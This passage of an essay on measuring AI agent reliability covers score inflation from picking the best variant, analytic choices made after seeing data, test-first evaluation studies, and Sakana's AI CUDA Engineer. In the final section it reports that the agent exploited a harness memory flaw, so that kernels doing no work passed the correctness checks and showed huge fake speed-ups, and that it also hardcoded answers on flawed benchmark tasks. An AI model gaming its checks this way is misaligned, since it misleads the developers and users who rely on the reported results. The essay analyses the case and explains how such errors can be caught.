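| 10 | 67–68% | 62% |
| 100 | 72% | 64% |

The calculation treats the variants' scores as independent, but variants that face the same tasks will often fail the same ones. If their results were as correlated as those of repeated attempts by GPT-6 Astra in ShellBench (about 0.63), the best of ten would average 64 to 65% on 100 tasks. The excess is smaller than it would be with independent scores, but it could still turn a tie with a competitor into a lead.

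Real variants do differ in quality, so picking the highest scorer is a sensible way to build an agent. Publishing the winning score is a mistake, because that score includes the luck that helped the variant win. On 100 fresh tasks, the winner from the example would average 60%. The same inflation occurs when a developer enters several private variants on a public leaderboard and publishes only the best.

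### Forking paths

The late team's score is still open to doubt even if the team read the transcripts, chose one sensible set of rules and calculated only one score. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain why in *The garden of forking paths*. They distinguish fishing, in which a researcher runs many analyses and reports the best, from running a single analysis that would have been different had the data been different. They think good researchers commonly do the latter and then take the criticism as an accusation of fishing.

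Their example is an imaginary study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when the questions are about health care or the military. The theory is that context matters. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that perhaps women are more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide how to divide a seven-point scale of party loyalty and what to do with independents. Each decision can be reasonable, and the researcher may run only one analysis, but many different datasets would have led to a significant result through some set of reasonable decisions.

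A 5% significance level depends on what would happen with other data, because it gives the share of cases in which chance alone would produce such a result. This makes it relevant to ask what researchers would have done with other data, though Gelman and Loken admit that criticising people on those grounds may seem unfair. If the analysis would have changed with the data, the 5% applies to a fixed analysis that the researchers didn't use.

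Something similar can happen to the refund shop without any dishonesty. Suppose it tests an agent with a true success rate of 60% on 100 tasks, ten in each of ten equally hard categories. Gift cards score worst by chance. Someone points out that they run on an older system that the shop plans to replace, so the team leaves them out. If angry customers had scored worst, someone might have pointed out that the customers in those ten tasks were unrealistically rude. On average, the worst category has 3.6 successes in ten, so dropping it raises the expected score to (60 − 3.6)/90, or nearly 63%. Dropping the two worst raises it to about 65%. The team made only one or two exclusions, gave an honest reason for each and never compared a list of possible exclusions.

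So a team can pick its measure based on the results without realizing it, and even a sincere denial won't settle whether it did.

Gelman and Loken note that having many possible ways to analyse the data would not be a huge problem where real differences and samples are large and measurement is precise. If an agent rises from 20% to 90% on a thousand well-graded tasks, no reasonable choice of exclusions will make the improvement disappear. But the refund shop's correct figures range from 54% to 94% depending on what it counts. Bell and Kampman recommend a multiverse analysis, which calculates the result for every reasonable combination of choices to show how far the conclusion depends on them. This works even for a team that made its choices late, provided somebody lists the reasonable choices fairly.

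### What an early date tells an outsider

If a team published every transcript, measure and variant it tried, readers could see for themselves much of how it chose what to report. Would knowing when the team set the rules for the test then add anything?

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting a theory to the accidents of the data as well as to the pattern behind them. They imagine two scientists. Penny forms her theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before forming hers. If both arrive at the same theory, its history is irrelevant. If their theories differ but an observer can inspect both, the observer can compare them directly, using a score that rewards a close fit and subtracts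 a penalty for each adjustable part:

score = log(probability of the data under the model's best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parts.

Once the observer has that score, it no longer matters who predicted what. If the observer can't see the theories or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is a sign that she didn't overfit.

Buyers of agents are usually in that last position. The late team could also have adjusted its rules, by changing the grader, the exclusions, the list of tasks or the number of attempts, and a buyer seldom learns how many settings it considered. The rules can still contain clues. If the late team publishes the shop's whole table of figures, a buyer can see that it chose 83% when it could have reported 94%, which suggests it wasn't just looking for the highest number. A rule such as "the right customer received the right amount" is less suspicious than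 "refunds passed within three attempts, excluding gift cards and messages written in capitals".

In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) uses a thought experiment to argue that it can matter a great deal whether a prediction was made before the result. A man watches 99 tosses of an ordinary coin, reports the results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. A woman predicts all 100 results before the first toss, also with heads for the 100th, and her first 99 predictions turn out to be right. Both have made the same statement about the 100 tosses, and the same 99 results support it. Yet people Maher asked gave the man's final prediction a probability of about a half and the woman's a probability near one.

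This is because her success is evidence about her method. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, roughly one in 630 billion billion billion. Even someone who had thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that she could predict coin tosses should now be almost certain that she can. The man's 99 correct results don't show that he can predict tosses, because he had already read the results. Maher argues that how the data came to fit the hypothesis is also part of the evidence, contrary to people who think that only the hypothesis and the data matter.

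He adds that prediction has an advantage only while the method's reliability is in doubt, a condition that defenders of prediction often leave out. If an observer already knows that the method is perfectly reliable, or that it is pure guesswork, a correct prediction adds nothing. The philosopher Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. The man who has watched them and continues the pattern is then about as believable as the woman who predicted them, because anyone can see that the tosses are connected. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, denies that the order in time matters in itself. He thinks it matters whether someone needed the data to construct the theory.

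Roger White makes the argument by comparing a theorist to an archer. A theory's fit with the data is some evidence that the theorist aims well, meaning that her way of choosing theories tends to hit the truth, but only if she didn't design the theory to fit. White thinks this difference matters even when everyone has all the data, because people cannot fully inspect how reliable their own instruments and habits of judgement are. For the same reason, a buyer who had read all the late team's transcripts might still not know how good the team was at choosing measures.

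The early team deserves less credit than the comparison with coin tosses suggests, though, because it fixed a test but didn't predict the result. If it had also written down on Monday that the agent would score between 80 and 85%, and had made similar forecasts correctly for several agents, buyers would have good reason to trust its judgement of the next one. Without a forecast, its Monday rules show only that Tuesday's results didn't influence the choice of measure. A buyer still needs that assurance to accept the 83% as reported.

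### Where order and independence come apart

A score is more credible when the test is independent of the result, meaning that the team would have used the same measure, exclusions and threshold however the trials had turned out. Fixing the test early is a sign of independence, but it doesn't guarantee it, and a test fixed after the result can still be independent.

A test can be independent even if it is fixed after the result. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein devised general relativity, but he seems not to have used it to build the theory, so many philosophers count the oddity as a successful prediction. Similarly, the shop could run its 200 trials and then ask an outsider who hasn't seen the transcripts to write the grading rules. Computer scientists have also devised a reusable holdout, which lets a team test against the same held-out tasks repeatedly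 while limiting what it can learn from them.

A test can also be written early and still not be independent. Suppose the shop's staff have used the agent for three months and know that it mishandles gift cards. On Monday they write a set of tasks that includes no gift cards, and on Tuesday they run it. What they already knew about the agent shaped the test, even though they wrote it before the trials. Or suppose a team commits in advance to running ten variants and publishing the highest score. Even if the team does exactly that, the score is likely to be several points too high. The early date gives buyers false confidence unless the team also publishes the plan, so that buyers can correct the score.

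Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that committing early also has a drawback, because a scientist who has already stated a hypothesis has a reason to bend the data towards it, while one who hasn't can fit the hypothesis to the data. The bending need not be deliberate. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by a slight brightening of electric sparks. More than 40 French scientists reported seeing the effect too, but N-rays do not exist. A team that has promised 80% and is looking at 78% may likewise be quicker to blame a few more of its failed trials on server trouble. Dellsén's point is compatible with Maher's, since early commitment can make the choice of hypothesis more trustworthy and the data less so.

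However, his argument is weaker for companies than for scientists, because it assumes that people who haven't yet stated a hypothesis have no stake in what the data show. A company selling an agent wants a high score whether or not it has set a pass mark, so waiting to set one gives it more choices without removing the motive to distort the data. A team can address distorted data by having someone else grade the trials or by publishing the transcripts, and it can do either while still fixing its rules in advance.

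The two scores of 83% are equally good evidence about the agent for someone who sat with both teams all week, read the server log and saw that neither would have accepted any other rule. The shop that is thinking of buying the agent wasn't there and has only the two reports and their dates. For the shop, the early team's report is better evidence because Tuesday's results could not have influenced Monday's rules. This advantage depends on the shop being able to believe the date, and preregistration helps with that. If the late team wants the same trust, it can run the agent again on fresh tasks under the rules it wrote on Wednesday.

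## Should the tests be written before the agent?

The early and late teams both had a working agent to test. A shop that hasn't built one yet can write its refund tasks first and build until the agent passes them, or it can build an agent, watch it work, and write tests for whatever goes wrong. The first approach is the strict form of evaluation-driven development.

Supporters of writing the tests first give three main reasons. Builders misjudge how well their systems work, so they need measurements. Tests written late tend to capture whatever the agent already does instead of what the builders wanted. Early tests also take less work.

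### Do builders misjudge their systems?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) provides striking evidence of misjudgement from a randomised trial of programmers using AI tools. The trial recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed real jobs that their projects needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each job. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers completed 246 jobs, reported their working times and, at the end, estimated how much time AI had saved them.

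| | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The programmers' forecasts for individual jobs correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell a long job from a short one. But they were wrong about whether AI helped, and they barely changed their minds after doing the work.

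The programmers defined each job before it was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so generating more code or splitting one job into three could not make AI look productive. The size of the slowdown is less certain than its direction. The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown, which fell to 19% (95% interval: 2% to 39%) after the researchers corrected for the AI jobs being slightly harder. Becker and colleagues also warn that their programmers knew large, mature projects unusually well, which left less for AI to contribute.

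These results describe the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 jobs. The ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back jobs they didn't want to do by hand. One finished none of the jobs for which the coin flip ruled out AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. It thinks the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates, so the 2025 trial is not good evidence that current tools slow programmers down.

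The misjudgement is the more lasting finding. Asking people how fast they worked is still an uncertain substitute for timing them. METR (2026) separately surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI, and according to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Value and speed can differ, since people using AI may take on different work, but the programmers in the first trial would also have reported a gain.

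None of these studies asked builders how often their own agent fails. A shop's developers have transcripts and complaints to correct their impressions, though they also have more reason to hope the agent works. The trial therefore supports the first reason only by analogy. It also supports measuring at some point, but not necessarily at the start, since a test written in the sixth month can correct a false impression as well as one written in the first.

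In the follow-up, METR struggled to find out how long work took without AI once programmers had stopped working that way. This suggests that if the shop ever wants to claim that its agent makes fewer mistakes than its staff, it should count the staff's mistakes while they still handle refunds.

### What an early test captures

Anthropic argues that product requirements turn into test cases naturally at the start, while a team that waits too long ends up "reverse-engineering success criteria from a live system". Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days. One engineer counts from the order and another from the delivery, and neither notices the difference until someone has to write a task about a customer who returns an item 31 days after ordering it. If nobody writes that task, the agent will choose which date to count from, and a team that builds its tests from transcripts six months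 later may record that choice as the correct one.

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks because early changes to an agent have large effects, which small samples can detect. With 30 tasks and one trial of each, luck typically moves the difference between two versions' scores by 10 to 12 percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 80% will stand out, but a later rise from 80% to 85% won't. For that later rise to be as large as two standard deviations, each version would need about 460 tasks, or fewer if both versions ran the same ones. A small set is therefore good enough to guide early development, but much too small to support most reliability claims.

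However, the guide says to draw those tasks from "real failures", which a team can't collect before the agent exists. Anthropic accepts that manual testing and intuition can take a team surprisingly far at the prototype stage. Its coding agent, Claude Code, began with quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. Tests came later, first for narrow matters such as concise answers and file edits, and then for more complex behaviour such as overcomplicated solutions. The team at Bolt, which makes an agent for building apps, already had many users when it started work on tests, and it built its testing system in three months.

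Anthropic chose these success stories, and no one can say how either product would have fared with tests first. But they show that a team can start writing tests late and still build a widely used agent. Anthropic says that tests speed up development whenever a team creates them, so its argument supports having tests more strongly than writing them first.

A test written early can also fail an agent for a solution the test's writers didn't foresee. In a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, a successor to the airline and retail benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. The grader failed it because the task's writers had expected a different answer. Someone who read the transcript could see that the agent had served the customer well, and could then decide whether the airline would want its staff to do the same.

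### Failures nobody foresaw

In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no." They argue that, unlike conventional software, a system built on a language model can fail in so many ways that nobody can anticipate which will occur. A team that writes tests for imagined errors may get stuck deciding what to test, and may spend its time on measures that make no difference to users. They recommend starting with error analysis, which means examining what the system did and working out what went wrong. The team then writes tests for the errors it found that matter enough to be worth testing for.

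They make an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like, such as a rule that the agent must never mention competitors. The refund shop has several rules like that. It already knows that no refund should exceed the price paid, so it can write that test before building anything.

The exception is broader than it may seem, because a test of the outcome can define success without listing the possible failures. If Mara is due €40, a single comparison with the correct database catches an agent that refunds €400, sends the €40 to another customer or refunds nothing, even if whoever wrote the test foresaw none of these mistakes. Husain and Shankar's argument is stronger against checks for particular mistakes, such as a search of the transcript for rude phrases.

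Foresight still matters for choosing which situations to test and for catching damage that the grader doesn't check for. A team that never thinks of gift cards won't write a gift-card task. An agent could refund Mara correctly but email her the details of a stranger's order, and the database would still be in the expected state. Reading transcripts from real use is a better way to find such problems than trying to imagine them.

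Incomplete tests can also lead developers to make the wrong changes. Anthropic describes its work on web search, where the model had to look up the weather but answer from memory when asked who founded Apple. A team that tests only whether the agent searches when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's developers tested both kinds of question and still needed many rounds of changes to the instructions and the tests.

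The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Anthropic wants the first tasks to come from real failures, and Husain and Shankar accept early tests for known constraints. They disagree mainly about testing abilities that an agent doesn't have yet. Such tests are particularly useful to Anthropic because it often builds features that work only passably today and bets that models will improve within months. When a new model arrives, the low-scoring tests show which features have improved as hoped. A company that needs a working refund agent by spring has less use for these tests.

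### Standards that change during grading

Writing tests first is harder still if people don't know what they want until they see some outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found signs of this when they tried out EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. (The lead author is the same Shankar, so the study and the "Generally no" aren't independent opinions.)

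EvalGen uses a language model to suggest criteria from the developer's prompt, in plain words, such as a word limit. The developer edits, deletes or adds to them. A model then writes several checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a grading model, while the developer marks a sample of outputs good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen selects the check that agrees best with those marks. It also reports how many bad outputs the selected checks catch and how many good ones they wrongly fail.

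The researchers recruited nine people with experience of building products on language models, who thought aloud while using the tool for up to 40 minutes. The researchers had instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them in a sentence. The participants had to produce a set of checks for the model's output, though they could change the task.

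Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't thought of. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the entries to be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes copied "#Nike" from a tweet and sometimes wrote "Nike", and had to work out whether either was acceptable. One participant gave bad marks to outputs that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

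People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria found doing so very useful. Another participant, who had chosen criteria first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing.

The researchers conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people in one short session, working mostly on a task that someone else had set. The researchers consider whether criteria might settle with more time, but doubt it. The study also covered single outputs, not agents. It is good evidence that experienced developers' criteria can drift, but not that they always will.

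Some criteria are less likely to drift than others. Under the policy, Mara is due €40, and reading a hundred transcripts shouldn't change that. The standard for a suitably apologetic email to her is more likely to change. Descript, a company whose agent edits videos, tests for three broad qualities, which Anthropic summarises as "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". A team could write those down before building anything, but people will probably work out what "well" means for a particular video from examples. Descript has people check its automatic graders from time to time.

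Drift can mean that a developer has learned something or has lowered the standard to suit the model. The participant who noticed the hashtags had found a real gap in the criteria. The two who went from "all" to "most" may have found the original rule too strict for any real use, or may have got used to the mistakes. Such a change can have a large effect on a score. If a model lists three entries per tweet and each has an independent 90% chance of being a proper noun, 73% of its outputs pass under "all", while 97% of the same outputs pass under "most".

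Shankar and colleagues compare criteria drift to teachers adjusting their marking scheme as they see more students' work, then re-marking the earlier papers. Re-marking makes the grades consistent, but the standard still depends partly on the outputs being graded, much as the choice of analysis can depend on the data in Gelman and Loken's "garden of forking paths". A developer who wants to publish a pass rate can use the first batch of outputs to settle the criteria, then grade a second batch without changing them.

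### What early tests cost

The claim that writing tests early takes less work has the weakest support. Anthropic says that tests get harder to build the longer a team waits, and that the work is visible at once while the benefits accumulate later, but it gives no figures. Its most concrete example is switching to a new model, which teams with tests can do in days while teams without them face weeks of checking. But any team that has tests when the new model comes out saves that time, even if it wrote them only a month before.

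Writing tests early can also waste work if the team later throws them away. Suppose a test takes one hour to write before the agent exists and two hours afterwards, because someone has to reconstruct what the shop intended. Writing early then saves labour only if more than half of the early tests survive. Most tests of rules about money probably would. Husain and Shankar's warning about wasted effort seems more likely to apply to an agent whose purpose is still changing.

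Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, use the term for something broader than writing tests first. They set out a process with four steps, which a team repeats for as long as the agent is in use:

1. The team plans the evaluation from users' goals, legal requirements and a first design of the agent, and ranks the situations to test by how much harm a failure could do.
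2. It develops test cases from existing benchmarks, specialist knowledge, earlier results and artificial data.
3. It tests the agent before release and goes on monitoring it in use, looking at intermediate steps such as plans and tool calls as well as final results.
4. It uses the findings to adjust the running agent and, for deeper problems, to redesign it or change its model.

One of their examples is an assistant for tax returns. The developers would choose benchmarks for basic skills such as searching the web, and take cases from the tax code. Tax professionals would contribute hard cases, such as conflicting interpretations of the home office deduction. A language model could then write cases that rarely appear in records, such as a company in the middle of a merger.

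In this process, planning comes before building, but the tests keep changing. Xia and colleagues think the older practice of writing a fixed pass-or-fail test before each piece of code suits agents poorly. That practice assumes stable requirements and ends when the software goes into use. Agents, however, meet requests that nobody specified and that may have several acceptable answers. They rate the older practice "low" for suitability and their own process "high", but these ratings are their judgement, not the result of a trial.

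They also reviewed 134 academic sources and 27 tools and other sources from industry. In 125 of the academic sources, evaluation took place only before release, and just 39 reported using the results to improve the design. In industry, 22 of the 27 sources fed results back into development. Academic researchers seem to have mostly used tests to judge finished systems, while people in industry were already using them to build. The main search dates from June 2024, so the proportions may have changed.

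Continuous adjustment is a sensible way to run a refund agent, but it complicates public claims. If the agent, the tasks and the grading all changed between March and June, a buyer can't tell which of those changes raised the score from 80% to 90%.

### Experiments on test-first programming

Programmers were arguing about whether to write tests before code long before there were agents. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a small automated test that fails, writes just enough code to pass it, tidies the code and starts again, ideally every five to ten minutes. *Causal Factors, Benefits and Challenges of Test-Driven Development* (2021) describes test-last development as writing tests after a feature to verify it. *A Comparative Case Study on the Impact of Test-Driven Development* (2017) points out that test-driven development, despite its name, is a way of developing software, not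 testing it. The study compared one test-driven project with two test-last projects and found that the test-driven project's tests covered significantly more of its code. With only three projects, though, the difference could come from the teams.

Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, examined which part of the method produces its effects. They taught test-first and test-last methods to 39 professional programmers in five-day workshops at two companies. The programmers then worked alone on up to three coding tasks: steering a vehicle around a grid, keeping score in bowling, and extending a concert recommendation system. Software in their code editors recorded every step, producing 82 complete records. For each record, the researchers calculated the share of work cycles that began with a test, the typical cycle length, how much that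 length varied, and the share of cycles spent tidying code.

The researchers then looked for the combination of these factors that best predicted code quality and speed of work. Neither of the two resulting models included the order in which tests and code were written. Shorter and steadier cycles were associated with better code, although the evidence for steadiness was weaker. Cutting a cycle from 50 minutes to eight was associated with an improvement in quality of about 14 percentage points. The factors left in the models explained only about 12% of the variation in quality and 10% in speed.

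Fucci and colleagues conclude that order had no important influence, and that the benefits attributed to writing tests first may come from working in small, regular steps. However, their study can't rule out that order matters about as much as the length and steadiness of the steps. The correlation between test-first work and quality was 0.12, while those for length and steadiness were 0.27 and 0.36 in absolute value. With 82 records, a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value from about −0.10 to 0.33, and the range should be wider still because many of the records come from the same people.

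The programmers wrote tests first in only a third of their cycles on average, so the study provides little evidence about people who always do. The researchers did not control who wrote tests first, and they describe the study as observational.

Earlier reviews don't settle the question either. Of the three that Fucci and colleagues summarise, one found that test-driven development moderately improved quality, but less so in the most rigorous studies. Another found an improvement only in the high-quality studies. The third found a small benefit over the traditional method of finishing each stage before starting the next, but in academic studies that compared test-first with test-last work in similarly short cycles, test-first did worse. Results on productivity were inconclusive in all three.

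The result about cycle length may carry over loosely to agents, since a team that tests after each small change can tell which change caused a problem. But an ordinary program usually gives the same result every time, and a test takes seconds, while the shop needs repeated trials. At the $1.10 per attempt that GPT-6 Astra cost in ShellBench, a full run of 200 trials would cost $220, which is too expensive to repeat every five minutes. A team that wants short cycles needs a small, cheap set of tasks for daily use and can save the full set for larger changes.

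The result about order is harder to apply to agents, which often start with unclear requirements, because the programmers in the workshops received complete requirements that never changed. Fucci and colleagues acknowledge that writing tests first may help people understand and correct unclear requirements, a benefit their study couldn't detect. But participants in the EvalGen study clarified their requirements by looking at outputs, which requires a system that already produces them. The programming experiments didn't compare these two ways of clarifying requirements.

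### Steering the work and supporting a claim

Most of this dispute matters only to builders, since a buyer has little reason to care whether writing tests early saved the developers labour or whether they worked in ten-minute cycles. In Fucci and colleagues' study, the programmers' tests guided their work, but the researchers measured its quality with separate acceptance tests of their own.

Tests that are useful for guiding development can be misleading in an announcement. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which target tasks the agent struggles with and should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which check that the agent can still do what it did before and should score close to 100%. Once an agent passes a capability task dependably, the task can move to the regression set. The same refund agent could therefore score 30% on the capability tests and 98% on the regression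 tests. Both scores help the developers, but neither is an estimate of how many customers will get the right refund, because the team chose the tasks according to how well the agent was doing on them.

A set of observed failures has a similar problem, because some of the tasks will pass on a second run even if nothing has improved. Suppose the shop takes Husain and Shankar's advice, collects 40 tasks that its agent failed once, rewrites the instructions and runs the tasks again. If the rewrite had no effect, an agent with a one-in-five chance of failing each task would still pass about 32 of the 40. If failures clustered in particular tasks, as they did for GPT-6 Astra in ShellBench, about nine would pass. To measure the effect of the new instructions, the shop should rerun the old version on the same tasks and compare the results. It should also test tasks that the agent used to pass, since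 the new instructions may have broken some.

Criteria drift matters to buyers as well as builders because it can change what a published number means. Writing tests early leaves a record that can reveal such a change. If the shop wrote down in January that every refund must be exact, and its June announcement counts refunds within €5 as correct, anyone who can see both versions can ask why the standard changed, and there may be a good reason. A shop that wrote nothing down until June can't show whether it ever had a stricter standard.

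A team that writes its tests after building the agent can still make a sound claim about reliability if it first settles on a definition of success and then tests the agent on fresh tasks.

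## Claims published before there was sound evidence

Some developers publish a claim before they have defined success or tried the agent on fresh tasks. The refund shop could advertise "nine refunds in ten right" after a few successful demonstrations, without any relevant test. It could also base the claim on 200 trials scored by the grader that reads only the closing messages, but those trials would test the wrong thing.

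Both adverts would mislead Mara, but the shops need different remedies. The first needs to run a test, and it can find that out by looking for results in its own files. The second has results that its staff believe, so it won't notice the mistake until someone checks whether the test works. Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, was in the same position as the second shop in February 2025.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

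Neural networks mostly run on graphics chips. A kernel is a small program that performs an operation on such a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing kernels for its chips. Most researchers never write kernels, because PyTorch, a popular software library, supplies ready-made ones. A faster kernel saves time and electricity whenever someone uses it, but few engineers can write good ones.

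On 20 February 2025, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, presented an agent that writes kernels by itself. They tried it on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 PyTorch tasks. For each task, the agent worked roughly like this:

1. A language model translates the PyTorch code into a kernel.
2. The evaluation harness runs the kernel and compares its result with PyTorch's. If they differ, the model gets a summary of the error and tries again.
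3. Once a kernel works, several models propose faster variants, four at a time, and the harness checks and times them.
4. The models see up to five of the correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and try to improve on them.

Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reported the company's claim that the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch for common operations. On a web page published with their paper, Lange and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another. They also released more than 17,000 kernels, which they described as verified.

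The paper's median speed-up was only 1.34 times across all 250 tasks, and 1.13 times on the simplest tasks, which are single operations such as matrix multiplication. "10 to 100 times" would have described only a few extreme results even if every measurement had been right.

Readers who downloaded the kernels could not reproduce the extreme speed-ups, and one of them, who posts as main_horse, helped identify the reason. *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page of personal notes on Scrapbox, records Sakana's response under 22 February, two days after the paper's date. Sakana said the agent had found a flaw in the harness's use of memory that let kernels escape the correctness check in a number of cases. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compared this flaw to a system marking its own homework. Sakana added that the agent could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, said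 it had strengthened the harness, and promised to revise the paper.

Sakana's statement doesn't explain the flaw in detail, but *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's makers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common trick that fits. The harness first computes the right answer with PyTorch, then reads the kernel's answer from the same memory. A kernel that does nothing leaves PyTorch's answer in place, so the harness records the kernel as correct and almost instant.

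Sakana had already seen a similar problem. According to Halfacree, it threw out some early results because the agent had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. A public warning was also available six days before the announcement, in a METR analysis of KernelBench dated 14 February that found problems in about 40 of the benchmark's tasks.

A flaw like this matters much more in a search than in a single test. Sakana's agent produced about 30,000 kernels, or around 120 per task. Suppose only one kernel in a thousand passed the harness without doing the work. If the kernels were independent, the chance that a given task had at least one fake would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%, which is about 28 of the 250 tasks. Because a fake skips the work, it would probably be the fastest kernel for its task, and the search would select it. The most impressive results would then be the most likely to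 be false. The kernels weren't actually independent, since the models were given earlier successes and could copy the trick.

### Speed-ups before and after the repair

In September 2025, much the same team published robust-kbench, a replacement for KernelBench. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that a newer version of the agent achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks they considered flawed.

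| Measurement | Speed-up over PyTorch |
|---|---|
| Original announcement, common operations | 10 to 100 times |
| Original paper, median of all 250 tasks | 1.34 times |
| Chief executive's preliminary estimate after the error | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Newer agent, average of 200 KernelBench tasks | 3.13 times |
| Newer agent, same tasks without the flawed ones | 1.49 times |
| Newer agent, best result on robust-kbench | 2.5 times |
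| Nvidia's review of the original kernels, average of those it accepted | 1.13 times |

The third row comes from a Nikkei Asia report listed in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which gives Ha's estimate as an improvement of 10% to 100%.

The drop from 100 times to 2.5 doesn't isolate the effect of the original flaw, because the newer version of the agent used newer language models and had extra checks. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 is easier to interpret, because the agent is the same and only the list of tasks changes.

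But "flawed" covers two different things here. In one task, the last step before a simple rescaling is a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list in this task has only one number, so its share is 1 whatever the earlier steps produce. The agent wrote that 1 directly into its kernel and scored a speed-up of 124 times. Another task is to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal. This is the same as scaling each row of the first matrix. The agent's kernel used that shortcut, which the benchmark's PyTorch version did not, and ran 51 times faster.

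The first kernel would be useless if the list had two numbers in it. The second computes the right answer and speeds up code as inefficient as the benchmark's, but it doesn't help a programmer who already scales the rows. Nearly 90 of the 200 tasks appear on Lange and colleagues' lists of compromised tasks, most of them only because a language model judged the PyTorch version inefficient. The figure of 1.49 therefore excludes some genuine improvements as well as the fake ones. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab was more lenient with such tasks. It kept unusual or redundant operations that occur in real use and repaired most of the others.

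A year later, Hari, Balaji and colleagues at Nvidia re-examined the original kernels in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026). They took 59 KernelBench tasks that matter for language models. Sakana's collection had apparently correct kernels for 57 of them. For each task, a language model reviewed the fastest kernel and, if it rejected that one, moved on to the next. It reviewed 450 kernels and accepted one for each of 52 tasks. The accepted kernels were on average 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch.

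Hari and colleagues used a geometric mean, which multiplies n speed-ups together and takes the nth root. The choice of average matters because one undetected fake can greatly inflate the ordinary average. If nine kernels make no difference and a fake tenth appears to run 100 times faster, the ordinary average speed-up is 10.9 times, the geometric mean is 1.6 and the median is 1.

Their review has weaknesses too. They didn't run Sakana's kernels, so the 1.13 figure relies on speeds that Sakana reported. They were also comparing Sakana's agent with their own, which gave them some interest in a low figure. Still, that figure agrees with the original median for simple operations, and most of the later evidence suggests a typical gain of well under a factor of two. For comparison, PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, a later system, averaged a 1.56-times speedup over its baseline on KernelBench's 100 simplest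 tasks.

### Checks that could have caught the error

A chip can do only so many calculations per second and move only so much data. A kernel's running time therefore has a floor:

minimum time = the larger of (calculations ÷ peak calculation rate) and (bytes moved ÷ peak memory rate)

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers on Nvidia's H100 chip. The job takes about 137 billion calculations, and the chip's peak is about 990 trillion per second, so the calculations take at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. A kernel that seems to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds hasn't done the multiplication. If PyTorch took 0.25 milliseconds, a kernel that did the multiplication could be at most 1.8 times as fast.

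Hari and colleagues estimated these floors for all 59 of their tasks. A perfect set of kernels would have run a geometric mean of 7.46 times faster than PyTorch, even with lower-precision arithmetic allowed. The speedup on a single operation can be larger if the PyTorch version is very inefficient, but a developer who sees gains of 10 to 100 times on ordinary operations has good reason to look for a mistake.

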